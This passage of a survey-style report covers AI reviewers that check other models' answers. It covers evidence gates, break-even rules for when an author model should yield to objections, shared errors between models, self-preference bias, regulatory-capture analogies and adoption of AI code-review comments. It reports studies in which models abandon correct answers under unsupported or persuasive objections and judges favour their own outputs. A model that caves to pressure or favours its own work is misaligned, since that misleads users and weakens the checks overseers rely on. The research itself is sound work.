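| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 83 | 21 | 6 | 98 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 106 | 3 | 3 | 106 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 106 | 3 | 13 | 96 |

These reviewers spoiled between 3% and 12% of correct drafts, far below the 89% in Ali's policy task. Review still helped the weaker author, but it either made no difference to the stronger one or harmed it. The last row mixes two causes, since GPT-5.5 was both the weaker programmer and the reviewer of the better drafts. From the cases they read, the researchers thought that when a review did harm, the reviewer had tended to throw away a working solution and start again. They suggest making the reviewer decide whether to intervene before it writes anything, but Mistral's response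 to Ali's menu is a reason to test that first.

A good enough reviewer may not need a gate. In *SIRIS*, where models reviewed their own judgments about simulators, GPT-6 Astra corrected 14 of its 21 wrong choices and spoiled one of its 153 right ones. A gate could have protected at most one right answer, and might have blocked many of the 14 corrections. Unrestricted revision can raise accuracy even when it spoils a larger share of answers. In *Return or Revise?* (2026), which tested systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, always revising the draft raised accuracy by 6 to 10 points, although it spoiled about 3% of drafts.

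The nearest equivalent to Ali's comparison comes from contract review. In *RagHarnessDebugger*, Dechtiar, Katz and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite answer questions about nondisclosure agreements, with step-by-step reasoning turned off or minimized. Their system produced several candidate answers and chose one. A veto then restored the original answer if a model, having read the contract passages, independently objected to the new one. The researchers recorded every step and replayed the runs with the veto switched off.

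In 800 runs on 100 contracts, the system without the veto would have made 40 repairs and 46 spoils, a net loss of six. With the veto, it made 15 repairs and six spoils, a net gain of nine. On 22 other contracts, the veto turned a net loss of one into a net gain of seven. Limiting the power to replace answers therefore helped newer models too, but it prevented more than half of the repairs. Ali's gate prevented almost no repairs of violations. Much of the difference is probably due to the kind of evidence, since Ali's software could check a distance against a table, while the contract system had to rely on another model's opinion.

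A gate can also let the reviewer step in when the original answer is in doubt, instead of requiring evidence. *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026) studied systems that produce several answers and take the most common one, with a verifier that can overrule the vote. Letting the verifier overrule only close votes removed most of the damage it did. But even the best cut-off, which the researchers picked after seeing the results, gave 1,145 correct cases, compared with 1,141 for the vote alone.

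Many real requirements are not numerical. An airline's rules may say that a customer must confirm a booking before an agent makes it, and only the conversation shows whether that happened. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *PolicyGuard*, tested a reviewer that checks each such action against a list of named requirements. When it stops an action, it tells the agent what is missing. With the reviewer, GPT-5.4 handled 29 of 50 simulated airline tasks correctly on all four attempts, up from 23 without it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved from 36 to 39, and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 24 to 30. Individually, some of these gains could be due to chance, but the pooled results support an overall effect.

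A rival guard, written in ordinary code, had access only to the details of the action, not the conversation. With Sonnet, it lowered the total from 36 to 29 because it blocked actions that the rules allowed. The AI reviewer also needed the conversation. When Kang and colleagues hid it from a version of their reviewer that worked from the airline's policy text, that version approved no actions in 104 attempts at tasks that called for one.

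## When the author model gives way to an objection

Ali's evidence gate limits a reviewer that can replace an answer. If the author model accepts every objection, a reviewer that can only comment has the same power in practice.

Tang and Lin, in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, measured how often models yield and whether it helps. They used 1,989 yes-or-no questions: 890 on medical research, 299 on scientific claims and 800 on contracts. Each came with an excerpt meant to settle the answer. A model answered once, and the researchers then asked it to reconsider that answer under three conditions:

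- Neutral reflection: nobody disagreed.
- Anonymous disagreement: another assistant had given the opposite answer.
- Expert disagreement: another assistant, "specialized" in the field, had given the opposite answer.

The objections included no reasons. They also followed every first answer, right or wrong, so an objection gave the model no evidence about whether that answer was correct.

### When yielding raises accuracy

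On a yes-or-no question, every reversal is either a repair or a spoil, so the threshold from the opening section applies to an author's reversals too. If a share *a* of the first answers is right, and the model reverses wrong answers at rate *b* and right ones at rate *h*, yielding raises accuracy only when

*b*/*h* > *a*/(1 − *a*).

This is the break-even rule. The last column below shows what a model would have to achieve to break even if objections made it drop 10% of its right answers.

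| Initial accuracy | *b*/*h* must exceed | Share of wrong answers it must correct |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | More than 40% |
| 90% | 9 | More than 90% |
| 95% | 19 | Impossible |

At 95%, the model would lose 9.5 right answers in every 100 and could gain at most five.

If a question has more than two possible answers, a model can also swap one wrong answer for another. The rule still works if *b* counts only changes from a wrong answer to the right one.

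### Five older models

The main test used five models that are now old. Expert disagreement lowered the accuracy of all five by 1.9 to 16.1 percentage points.

| Model | First answers right | Wrong answers reversed (*b*) | Right answers reversed (*h*) | *b*/*h* | *b*/*h* needed | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.0% | 28.2% | 16.9% | 1.7 | 6.7 | −11.0 |
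| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 26.1% | 23.3% | 1.1 | 5.8 | −16.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 89.7% | 22.6% | 10.2% | 2.2 | 8.7 | −6.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.0% | 62.0% | 15.5% | 4.0 | 4.9 | −2.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 87.7% | 65.6% | 11.4% | 5.8 | 7.1 | −1.9 |

Every model was more willing to drop a wrong answer than a right one, but none was selective enough to avoid losing accuracy. The number of reversals is a poor measure of the damage. Claude Sonnet 4 reversed 471 answers and Llama 3.1 8B reversed 465, yet Claude lost seven times as much accuracy, because only 76 of its reversals corrected a wrong answer, compared with 210 of Llama's. A company that judges its reviewer by how often the author model accepts a comment could therefore be counting mostly right answers that were changed to wrong ones.

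Some of these reversals would have happened without any objection. Under neutral reflection, the five models changed between 3.4% and 13.1% of their answers. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, found a much higher rate on harder material. They asked five copies of GPT-4o the same exam questions and kept the ones where the copies disagreed. When they asked each copy to reconsider without seeing the other answers, it changed its answer 37% of the time. A test of a reviewer needs a comparison like this, or the reviewer will get credit and blame for changes the author would have made anyway.

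### What the expert label adds

The expert label made four of the five models reverse more answers than anonymous disagreement did, by 2.6 to 6.9 points. Gemini 2.0 Flash reversed 1.9 points fewer. The label's effect on accuracy ranged from a loss of 5.2 points for GPT-4o-mini to a gain of 2.4 points for Gemini.

The break-even rule explains why more reversals need not mean a bigger loss. The label raised the total number of reversals by about five points for both Llama and Mistral. With Llama, it added 4.3 points to the reversal rate for wrong answers and 5.4 to the rate for right ones. Right answers outnumbered wrong ones by almost five to one, so accuracy fell by 3.8 points. With Mistral, the label added 16.8 points to the rate for wrong answers and only 3.4 to the rate for right ones. The extra corrections offset most of the extra errors, and the remaining 0.9-point loss in accuracy could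 be chance.

The prompts in the main test also contained varying amounts of filler to make them similar in length. For a cleaner test, Tang and Lin removed the filler and gave the anonymous source and the expert the same two-sentence argument, so that the prompts differed only in the sentence describing the source. The expert label still raised reversals by 4.8 points for GPT-4o-mini, 5.6 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.4 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Accuracy fell by 4.8, 3.2 and 2.8 points respectively, although only GPT-4o-mini's loss was clearly more than chance. In four newer models, the label raised reversals by an average of 2.0 points.

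Other studies also found that labels matter less than disagreement. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026), agreement among several other models changed answers more than an authority label did. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) found that models endorsed a user's wrong opinion 63.7% of the time on average, and that the user's stated expertise changed the rate by no more than 4.4%. Removing job titles from a reviewer's messages is easy and worth doing, but it wouldn't solve most of the problem.

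A model can be right to listen to an expert, but how far it should move depends on how often the expert is right. Suppose an author is 90% sure of a yes-or-no answer, and a reviewer who is right 80% of the time disagrees. If the two make their mistakes independently, the chance that the author is right and the reviewer wrong is 0.9 × 0.2, or 0.18. The chance of the opposite is 0.1 × 0.8, or 0.08. Since they disagree, one of these must be true, so the author's answer still has a 0.18/0.26, or 69%, chance of being right, and the author should keep it.

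*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) compared models with this kind of calculation. Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, answered questions about the latitudes of cities and then saw advice from a second model with a stated accuracy. When the advice contradicted its answer, Gemma's confidence moved about 2.6 times as far as it should have. When the advice supported its answer, its confidence moved by almost exactly the right amount. After opposing advice, Gemma switched answers 39% of the time if it could see its own first answer and 85% of the time if it couldn't. A designer can therefore change how easily an author model yields by choosing what to show it.

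Gemma did, sensibly, switch more often when the adviser's stated accuracy was higher. The models in Tang and Lin's study also reacted to stated reliability. Adding "but they may be wrong" to the expert's description cut Claude Sonnet 4's reversals from 7.8% to 1.4%. But the researchers had made up these sources and their records, and the models had no way to know. A reviewer's success rate is useful to an author only if it comes from real tests, and the system, not the reviewer, should report it.

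### Newer models and objections with arguments

Tang and Lin tested four more recent models on 250 questions with somewhat different prompts. When an expert disagreed without giving reasons, GPT-5.6 Terra's accuracy fell by 8.8 points and Grok 4.5's by 4.8. Gemini 3.6 Flash's fell by 2.7, which could be chance.

Claude Opus 4.8 was the only model to clear the threshold. It needed to be about 8.2 times as likely to reverse a wrong answer as a right one, and it was 11.0 times as likely. But it reversed only seven of 249 usable answers, correcting four wrong ones and spoiling three right ones. One more spoiled answer would have cancelled the net gain of one. Opus also corrected four answers and spoiled three under neutral reflection, so the objection seems to have added nothing. It passed mainly by ignoring objections that gave it no reason to change, which was the right response to these objections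 but would waste a good reviewer's comments.

Opus did worse when the objection came with an argument. In the test without filler, an expert's argument led it to correct six of 27 wrong answers and abandon 11 of 221 right ones, a net loss of five right answers. The ratio of its correction rate to its abandonment rate fell to about 4.4.

A persuasive reviewer can badly mislead an author model while appearing to help it, as happened with GPT-4o-mini. After reading the expert's arguments, the model corrected 70% of its wrong answers but abandoned 27.7% of its right ones. Because 91.8% of its answers had been right to begin with, its accuracy fell by 19.7 points. Its correction rate was 2.5 times its abandonment rate, and it would have had to be more than 11 times as high for accuracy to improve.

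Arguments are weak evidence here because a model can write one for either side. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini use the excerpt to defend both the right and the wrong answer to each of 500 questions, and it stated the assigned answer in 998 of 1,000 attempts. Longer reasoning does not solve the problem. Reitich gave models another model's complete worked solutions to 500 arithmetic problems. Llama 3.2, the stronger solver, fell from 83.8% alone to 67.4% after seeing Mistral's solutions, while Mistral rose from 34.6% to 85.2% after seeing Llama's.

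An obvious remedy is to have the author model check the evidence before it gives way. Tang and Lin told models to revise an answer only if the excerpt itself supported the change. When an expert disagreed without giving reasons, this instruction cut the number of right answers that three older models changed to wrong ones from 171 to 76, and raised the number of wrong answers they corrected from 39 to 45. Their net loss fell from 132 answers to 31, so they still did worse than if they had ignored the objection. The instruction helped much less when the objection argued for a plausible misreading of the excerpt. The share of right answers that Claude Sonnet 4 abandoned fell from 24.7% to 20.2%, and no other model showed a clear improvement.

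### When an author should yield more

These experiments are a harsh test of review because the source objected to every answer, and about nine in ten were right. A useful reviewer objects mainly to wrong answers. The break-even rule still applies to such a reviewer, but *a* is then the accuracy of the answers it objects to. If half of its objections are correct, *a* is 50%, the threshold is 1, and every model in the table above would gain from yielding, provided its reversal rates stayed the same. If only a quarter are correct, *a* is 75%, the threshold is 3, and only Llama and Mistral would gain.

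An author model that yields too little can then become the bigger problem. *Precise but Uncoupled* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of organising review on 4,181 olympiad mathematics problems, using the open model gpt-oss-120b in every role. In the first, one copy of the model planned, another solved the problem and a third reviewed the answer. In the second, three copies discussed a shared answer and all had to approve it.

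| | Separate reviewer | Shared discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings that pointed to a real error | 86.1% | 64.4% |
| Useful criticism that changed the next answer | 33.6% | 93.5% |
| Right answers kept after a false alarm | 92% | 71% |
| Problems solved in the end | 85.2% | 89.2% |

The separate reviewer gave better warnings, but the solver usually kept its old answer. The discussion groups gave in to more false alarms and still solved more problems. The solver with a separate reviewer was about 4.2 times as likely to change its answer after useful criticism as after a false alarm, compared with 3.2 times in the discussions, so it was more selective. Selectivity determines whether yielding helps, but the size of the gain also depends on how often the author acts on good criticism. The two systems differed in other ways, and the discussions used about 50% more text, so yielding may not explain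 the whole gap.

Yang and colleagues also tried making the solver acknowledge each criticism, but the share of problems solved fell to 82.5%. Useful criticism changed the next answer only 17.5% of the time, since the solver could satisfy the requirement by replying politely without changing its answer.

Telling an author model to be more stubborn or more open has a similar weakness, because the instruction applies to good and bad objections alike. Hao and colleagues tested an intervention to discourage models from following their peers. It suppressed helpful changes along with harmful ones and did not detectably improve accuracy. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) describes the same trade-off across several methods, except on tasks where a model could work out the answer for itself before seeing what the others had said.

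### What an objection should contain

An objection should first identify the exact claim it disputes. A solution may quote a false equation in order to reject it, and correcting that equation can mislead the author model even if the correction is right. *Curbing Error Propagation in Reasoning Agents via Scoped Arithmetic Feedback* tested narrow feedback that quoted the disputed calculation and gave the exact value of each side, but only if a second model judged that the author model was asserting the calculation. The feedback did not propose a new answer. Across four groups of problems, it spoiled no right answers, while unrestricted feedback spoiled one to three in each group. The narrow feedback also repaired fewer wrong answers, and final accuracy differed by at most one question.

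The objection should also include a check that could prove it wrong. For code, this could be an input that makes the program fail, with the expected and actual results. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026) tested how coding agents respond to mistaken complaints that come without a failing test. The agents reversed themselves on 12.2% of the requirements their work already met. The rate fell to 0.02% when they recorded their claims about the work before reading the complaint and then followed a rule for when to revise. Neither step was enough alone, because agents without the record had to judge their work afresh after reading the complaint, and agents without the rule treated the complaint as an order.

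A quotation from a source document is a weaker check than a failing test, because the misleading arguments about medicine and contracts also referred to the excerpt. When no program or calculation can settle the point, the message should include the reviewer's measured success rate on similar objections. The author model can then weigh that rate against its own record, as in the 69% example.

If neither a check nor a good record supports an objection, the author model should keep its answer. Some correct objections will fail this test, so where a mistake would be serious, the system should send unsupported objections to a person or have the reviewer look for better evidence. For example, if a program might mishandle leap years, the reviewer should test it with the date 29 February before asking the author model to change anything.

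## Choosing a reviewer that does not share the author's errors

A reviewer will test a program with 29 February only if it suspects a problem with leap years. If it makes the same mistakes as the author model, it approves the wrong answers and there is no objection to weigh. Choosing the candidate with the highest exam score may not prevent this, because the score doesn't show which mistakes a model makes or how it reviews another model's answer.

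### Two reviewers with the same exam score

Bui and Mai compared reviewers on 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. Haiku-4-5 and GPT-5.4-mini each got 803 right on their own. Each then reviewed the answers of a third model, Haiku-5-5, which had got 786 right. The reviewer saw each answer with a short justification, then gave the final answer.

| Reviewer | Right alone | Repairs | Spoils | Right after review |
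|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku-4-5 | 803 | 98 | 122 | 762 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 803 | 93 | 66 | 813 |

The reviewers corrected almost the same number of errors, but Haiku-4-5 changed 56 more right answers to wrong ones. After its review, there were 24 fewer right answers than the author had without review.

A reviewer's solo score does not show how much its reviews would help, because review changes the total only where the reviewer's answer differs from the author's. Suppose an author and two candidate reviewers each get 80 of 100 questions right. One candidate gets the same 20 questions wrong as the author, so it cannot correct any of them. The other gets 20 different questions wrong, so it could correct all 20 of the author's errors but also spoil 20 right answers. Reading a draft can also change a reviewer's answers, so its solo score may not reflect the answers it would give during review.

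### Finding the better reviewer with few checked answers

Repairs and spoils are easy to count once someone has verified the right answers, but verification can be expensive. Bui and Mai designed an audit that checks only the questions that could still affect the choice:

1. The designer runs every option on the same batch of questions. The options are to keep the author's answer or to use the answer that a particular reviewer gives after reading it. The designer also sets a tolerance, such as finishing no more than seven right answers behind the best option in a batch of 700.
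2. For each pair of options, the software works out the largest lead that one could still have over the other. Questions on which they gave the same answer cannot add to it.
3. If some option cannot finish more than seven behind any rival, whatever the unchecked answers turn out to be, the designer chooses it and stops.
4. Otherwise, the designer verifies the question that the software expects to do most to narrow the rivals' possible leads, scores every option on it, and returns to step 2.

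For example, suppose one reviewer answers four questions A, B, A, D and another answers A, C, B, D. Only the second and third questions can separate them. If the right answer to the second is B, the first reviewer leads by one and the other can at most tie by getting the third right, so one check is enough to choose the first reviewer. If the right answer to the second is D, both reviewers are wrong, and the third question needs checking too.

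The audit needed an average of 223 checks per batch of 700, compared with 599 when the researchers checked questions in random order. Most of the reduction came from skipping questions on which every option agreed. Checking the disagreements in random order took 250 checks, so a designer could get most of the benefit with that much simpler rule.

Bui and Mai repeated the exercise with each of four models as the author. On new questions, the options chosen by audit were right 79.7% of the time, compared with 76.8% for those chosen by solo score. For two of the four authors, the option chosen by audit was to use no reviewer. Models often disagree on the set these questions came from, which probably made the choice of reviewer matter more than usual. In another test, in which a small model checked tables of forecasts, choosing by audit was no more accurate than choosing by solo score.

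The audit identifies the better option, but that option may still be bad. Bui and Mai also compared two methods of filling in a figure in 48 reports on electricity demand in Singapore. The methods gave the same figure in 43 reports. In the other five, both figures were wrong, so checking those five was enough to show that the methods were equally accurate on the 48 reports. When Bui and Mai recalculated all 48, they found that 35 of the 43 matching figures were wrong too, so each method had been right only eight times. A designer who wants to know whether the answers are good enough to release therefore also has to check a random sample of those on which everyone agreed.

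### A second review by the same model or another one

A designer who can run two reviews must choose between using the same reviewer twice and bringing in a different one. Song (2026) tested this choice in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, using ten Python programs, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, all written by Claude Opus 4.6. Each contained five planted errors (150 in total), such as a false fact, a contradiction or a missing function.

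Song compared ten kinds of review. In four, Claude reviewed its own work, either in the original conversation or in a new one. In the other six, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro or the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash reviewed the work, with or without seeing the request Claude had been answering. Each kind of review ran three times on each piece of work, for a total of 900 sessions.

Two reviews by Claude, each in a fresh session, found 64 of the 150 errors (42.7%), while one fresh Claude review and one by GPT-5.4 found 85 (56.7%). A gap this large is unlikely to be chance, but GPT-5.4 may have helped either because it was different or because it was a better reviewer. On the pieces where both GPT-5.4 sessions worked, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could easily be chance. The results support replacing the second Claude review with GPT-5.4, but they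 don't show that the remaining Claude review was worth keeping.

The two models also found more of the same errors than independent reviewers would. Claude found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 in common. If they had found errors independently, they would have found about 96 together instead of 85. Gemini 2.5 Pro, added as a third reviewer, found only two that the others had missed.

Using a reviewer from another company did not help when that reviewer was weak. Gemini 2.5 Flash found 20% of the errors when it saw the original request and 24% when it didn't, while a fresh Claude session found 27%. Gemini's overall score, which also accounts for false alarms, was no better than Claude's.

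Training a reviewer differently can also cause new mistakes. Using a keyword search, Song attributed 187 of the outside reviewers' 1,995 false alarms to gaps in their knowledge. In 136 of these, the reviewer objected that some feature or tool did not exist, probably because it had not learned about it. An author model that accepted such an objection would have removed something that worked.

The best reviewer seemed to depend on the kind of work. On the tutorials, every one of the six kinds of outside review scored higher than any of the four kinds of review by Claude. On code, a fresh Claude session scored highest, mainly because it raised fewer false alarms. There were only ten pieces of work of each kind, so this pattern needs to be tested again before anyone relies on it.

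Song left out 44 of the 900 sessions, 14 of which were failed calls. The other 30 made up a run in which Claude reviewed its own work in the original conversation. Most of the findings recorded in that run appeared word for word in the script that had written the files. The comparison of pairs did not use this run.

The small sample is a bigger problem. Claude found 56, 37 and 29 errors in its three fresh runs, and the main comparison uses the best run. Across all the runs, mixed pairs found 45% to 57% of the errors and Claude pairs found 30% to 43%, so mixed pairs always did better, but the totals varied widely. The software that matched findings to planted errors may also have favoured the mixed pair, because it looked for keywords from descriptions in Korean, and in the main run Claude wrote 20 of its 30 reviews in English.

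### How often models make the same mistakes

Larger studies confirm that models from different companies share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards, with 71 and 349 models. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second, compared with 33% and 13% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Part of the excess may come from the questions, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others.

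Wrong answers matched more often between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even from different companies. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark another's, the marker accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It therefore overrated most models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company.

Newer models still have this problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time. Their average error correlation, which is 0 if mistakes are unrelated and 1 if models always fail together, was 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as expected by chance.

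For two models that are each wrong a share *e* of the time, with an error correlation of *ρ*, the chance that the reviewer is wrong when the author is wrong is

*e* + *ρ*(1 − *e*).

With *e* at 8% and *ρ* at 0.56, this is about 60%. If the errors were unrelated, it would be 8%.

A less accurate reviewer may share fewer of the author's errors. The smaller open models in the same study were right only about 66% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.07 with those of the leading models. The table applies these averages to 1,000 two-way choices by an author that gets 920 right. It assumes that the reviewer chooses without seeing the author's choice and objects whenever the two choices differ.

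| Reviewer | Wrong answers it disputes (of 80) | Right answers it disputes (of 920) |
|---|---|---|
| 92% accurate, error correlation 0.56 | 32 | 32 |
| 66% accurate, error correlation 0.07 | 44 | 304 |

The weaker reviewer catches 12 more errors but raises 272 more false alarms. Under the break-even rule for yielding, its objections would help only if the author model were about seven times as likely to reverse a disputed wrong answer as a disputed right one. The stronger reviewer's objections would help if the author model were even slightly more likely to reverse wrong answers than right ones. Low error correlation is therefore of little use by itself.

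Adding more reviewers doesn't solve the problem either. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were related. Kohli then compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. The nine votes carried about as much information as two independent ones. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

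In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 open models on nine sets of tasks. They measured how much more accurate an author model's answers became when the system kept only those that a reviewer accepted. Reviewers from other model families gave the largest gains, and models checking their own answers gave the smallest. Models that were better at solving the problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or from models in the same family.

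Hossain and colleagues found no such benefit from changing companies. The average error correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models. The results may differ because the studies measured different things, but changing companies may also help less now that the best models have become more alike. A designer should count repairs and spoils for each pairing of author and reviewer instead of choosing a reviewer by its developer.

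### Models that prefer familiar answers

A reviewer can also favour an answer because it resembles the reviewer's own work. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) separates this bias from a justified preference for a better answer by comparing how different models ranked the same answer. Eight models answered 620 questions from practising doctors, and each then ranked all eight answers without seeing which model had written them. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven did. All eight models showed the bias, from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

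A simple count of wins would have exaggerated Claude Opus 5's bias. It ranked its own answer above 99.4% of its competitors, but the other models also ranked its answers highest, and its bias was 0.97 places. No doctors had finished checking the answers, so the study shows favouritism relative to other models but not how often that favouritism led to a bad medical judgment.

Showing the names reduced the bias by only 0.09 places, so hiding them is not much of a safeguard. The models were probably responding to something in the text, such as its style.

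*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found a similar preference for answers from the same model family. The researchers tested four families of older open models, and no model judged its own answers. Each family's answers got 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from a judge in the same family than from the other judges. The judges also found text from their own family easier to predict, giving each word or part of a word about twice the probability on average. When the researchers accounted for this in their statistical model, the family effect shrank by 61%. That doesn't prove that familiarity caused the preference, but familiarity is a more likely explanation than loyalty.

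### Shared error and capture

From the outside, a reviewer that shares the author's blind spots looks much like a captured one, because both approve work they should have stopped. The remedies differ, though. A designer can address a blind spot by using another model or an automated test, but fixing a captured reviewer requires changing who controls it.

Theories of capture usually involve a motive. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, quotes a definition in which regulation moves towards an industry's interests "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Shared training does not fit this definition, because an author model that learned from the same text as its reviewer has done nothing to influence the reviewer.

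Kwak argues that the definition leaves out part of what happened to American bank regulators before 2008. Regulators who sincerely wanted to serve the public could still come to see the world as bankers did, because they mixed with bankers and depended on them for information. This is closer to shared training, since nobody has to bribe or threaten the regulator. But the banks wanted lighter rules and worked to persuade regulators that these were good for everyone, whereas two models can share a mistake about leap years without anyone wanting it.

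When a reviewer approves an author's wrong answer, a designer can partly find out why by asking the reviewer the same question without showing it that answer. If the reviewer makes the same mistake, it probably approved the answer because it shares the author's error. If it answers correctly alone, it may have been deferring to the author, favouring a familiar style or following training that rewarded approval. The designer would need further tests to tell these causes apart.

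A low rate of objection is not enough to show capture. In their introduction to *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Carpenter and Moss complain that critics often treat a plausible story of capture as proof. Their example is an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railroad president not to seek the abolition of the new federal railroad commission, because he expected it to adopt the railroads' view as it grew older. The letter is evidence only of what Olney predicted, but scholars have often cited it as evidence that the prediction came true.

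The developer of an AI system has a motive to weaken a reviewer that objects too often, and the means to do it. Objections take time and money to address, and the developer can retrain the reviewer, raise its threshold for objecting or replace it. A Canadian prime minister, by contrast, can choose senators but cannot dismiss them for how they vote. None of the studies of AI reviewers described here tested whether developers weaken reviewers in this way, so the concern rests on incentives and on parallels elsewhere.

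Bank regulation offers one such parallel. The Office of Thrift Supervision, a former American regulator, depended on fees from the institutions it supervised. Kwak writes that it seemed to attract them by promising lax regulation. It also let one of them, IndyMac Bancorp, backdate a capital injection, which made the bank look stronger and spared it further restrictions. A developer has more control over its reviewer than a bank had over that agency, but this doesn't show that any developer has misused that control.

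Replacing a reviewer that objects too often can also be the right decision. Haiku-4-5 did more harm than good in Bui and Mai's test, and a developer would have had good reason to drop it. But judging a replacement only by its false alarms is risky. In Song's experiment, Gemini 2.5 Flash with the original request had the highest share of warnings that matched a planted error (35%) but found the fewest errors of the ten kinds of review. A replacement therefore needs the same test on planted errors as any new reviewer. If it catches fewer than the old one, the developer must decide whether the time saved is worth the errors it lets through. Someone who doesn't gain from faster releases should have a say.

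## AI code reviewers: advice that authors can ignore

Software projects already use AI reviewers, which can usually only advise. Many of these projects develop their code publicly on GitHub, so researchers can read the reviewers' comments and check what programmers did about them.

### How an AI agent reviews a change

A programmer who wants to change a project's code submits the edits as a pull request. Reviewers comment on particular lines, and the author replies or revises the code. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) explains that the reviewers then accept the change, reject it or wait for another version. Someone with authority over the project merges an accepted change into the main code.

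*Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (Sun, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) describes how a typical AI review tool works. When someone opens or updates a pull request, the tool compares the new code with the old and sends the differences to a language model with instructions to look for problems. It then posts the model's answer as a comment. A project can instead set the tool to run only on request, for example when a programmer adds a label. Some comments include replacement code that the author can apply directly.

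A tool that only comments cannot stop a merge. MPs have to respond to each Lords amendment, but a programmer can leave an AI comment unanswered and the change can still go ahead.

### How often programmers follow the advice

Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, collected 278,790 conversations about specific blocks of code in 300 open-source projects. AI agents started 155,397 and people started the rest. The researchers counted suggested code as adopted if a later edit changed the same line, brought it closer to the suggestion than to the original, and survived into the merged code. By this measure, programmers adopted 16.6% of the agents' suggestions and 56.5% of people's.

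Programmers adopted about 14,600 of the agents' 88,011 suggestions and about 14,500 of the 25,673 from human reviewers. They received six AI suggestions for each one they used, compared with fewer than two from people. The totals cover different periods, since the human reviews go back to 2022, while reviews by GitHub's Copilot, for example, count only from May 2025.

The gap is smaller when the count includes comments without suggested code. For human-written code, 24.5% of reviews started by an agent led to a related change without further exchanges between people and AI, compared with 47.6% of reviews started by a person.

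Between 85% and 87% of the conversations that agents started ended after the agent's first turn. Authors may have fixed some of the faults without replying, but the figures imply that about 60% of the agents' reviews of human-written code got neither a reply nor a related change.

An older study found an even wider gap. Sun and colleagues looked at 16 review tools in 178 repositories (stores of project code) and had enough data to trace what happened to the comments from four of them. Programmers acted on 0.9% to 19.2% of AI comments, depending on the tool, compared with 60% of human ones. Those tools ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the figures are weak evidence about current models.

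By contrast, AI reviewers look successful in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026), where 71% of 54,713 comments by three agents in 341 repositories were marked as resolved. But this rate is not comparable with the others, because a programmer can mark a comment as resolved after rejecting it.

| Study | What counts as success | AI reviewers | Human reviewers |
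|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Later edits deal with a specific point in the comment | 0.9% to 19.2%, by tool | 60.0% |
| Zhong and colleagues | The merged code uses the suggested code | 16.6% | 56.5% |
| Zhong and colleagues | A related change follows without further human-AI exchanges | 24.5% | 47.6% |
| Cynthia and colleagues | Someone marks the comment as resolved | 54.8% to 72.9%, by agent | Not measured |

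### What makes a comment lead to a change

Programmers acted more often on comments that pointed to specific lines. In Sun and colleagues' data, they acted on 6.5% to 19.2% of comments from tools that did this, but on at most 4.2% of comments from tools that commented on a whole file. The most widely used tool reviewed whole files with a short, general prompt, and about 40% of its comments contained no specific suggestion. The most successful tool used a prompt of more than 400 words that told the model to avoid generalities.

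Ready-made code helped too. Among AI comments with a specific suggestion, programmers acted on 23.2% of those that were more than half code, compared with 4.2% of those with no code. Cynthia and colleagues found a smaller difference, with 75.5% of comments with directly usable code being useful by their measure, compared with 64.6% of the others. They also tried to predict which comments would be useful from features such as length, clarity and the type of explanation. Given one useful comment and one that programmers had not accepted, their model would rank the useful one higher only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Whether a comment is useful therefore depends mostly on factors other than these features.

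Programmers who had already made more than about 1,000 contributions to the project acted on 3.3% of specific AI suggestions, while those with 124 or fewer acted on 16.1%. The more experienced programmers may know more about the code, or have less patience with the tools.

One senior developer changed position after a discussion with an AI review tool. The tool suggested a test to check that shortening a set of measurements preserved its exact start and end times. The developer replied that rounding would make the test fail. The tool then proposed allowing a difference of up to one measurement interval, and the developer adopted a version of the idea. The first suggestion was wrong in its details but identified a real gap in the tests, which a single round of comments would have left open.

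### Bad advice, weak powers or too many comments

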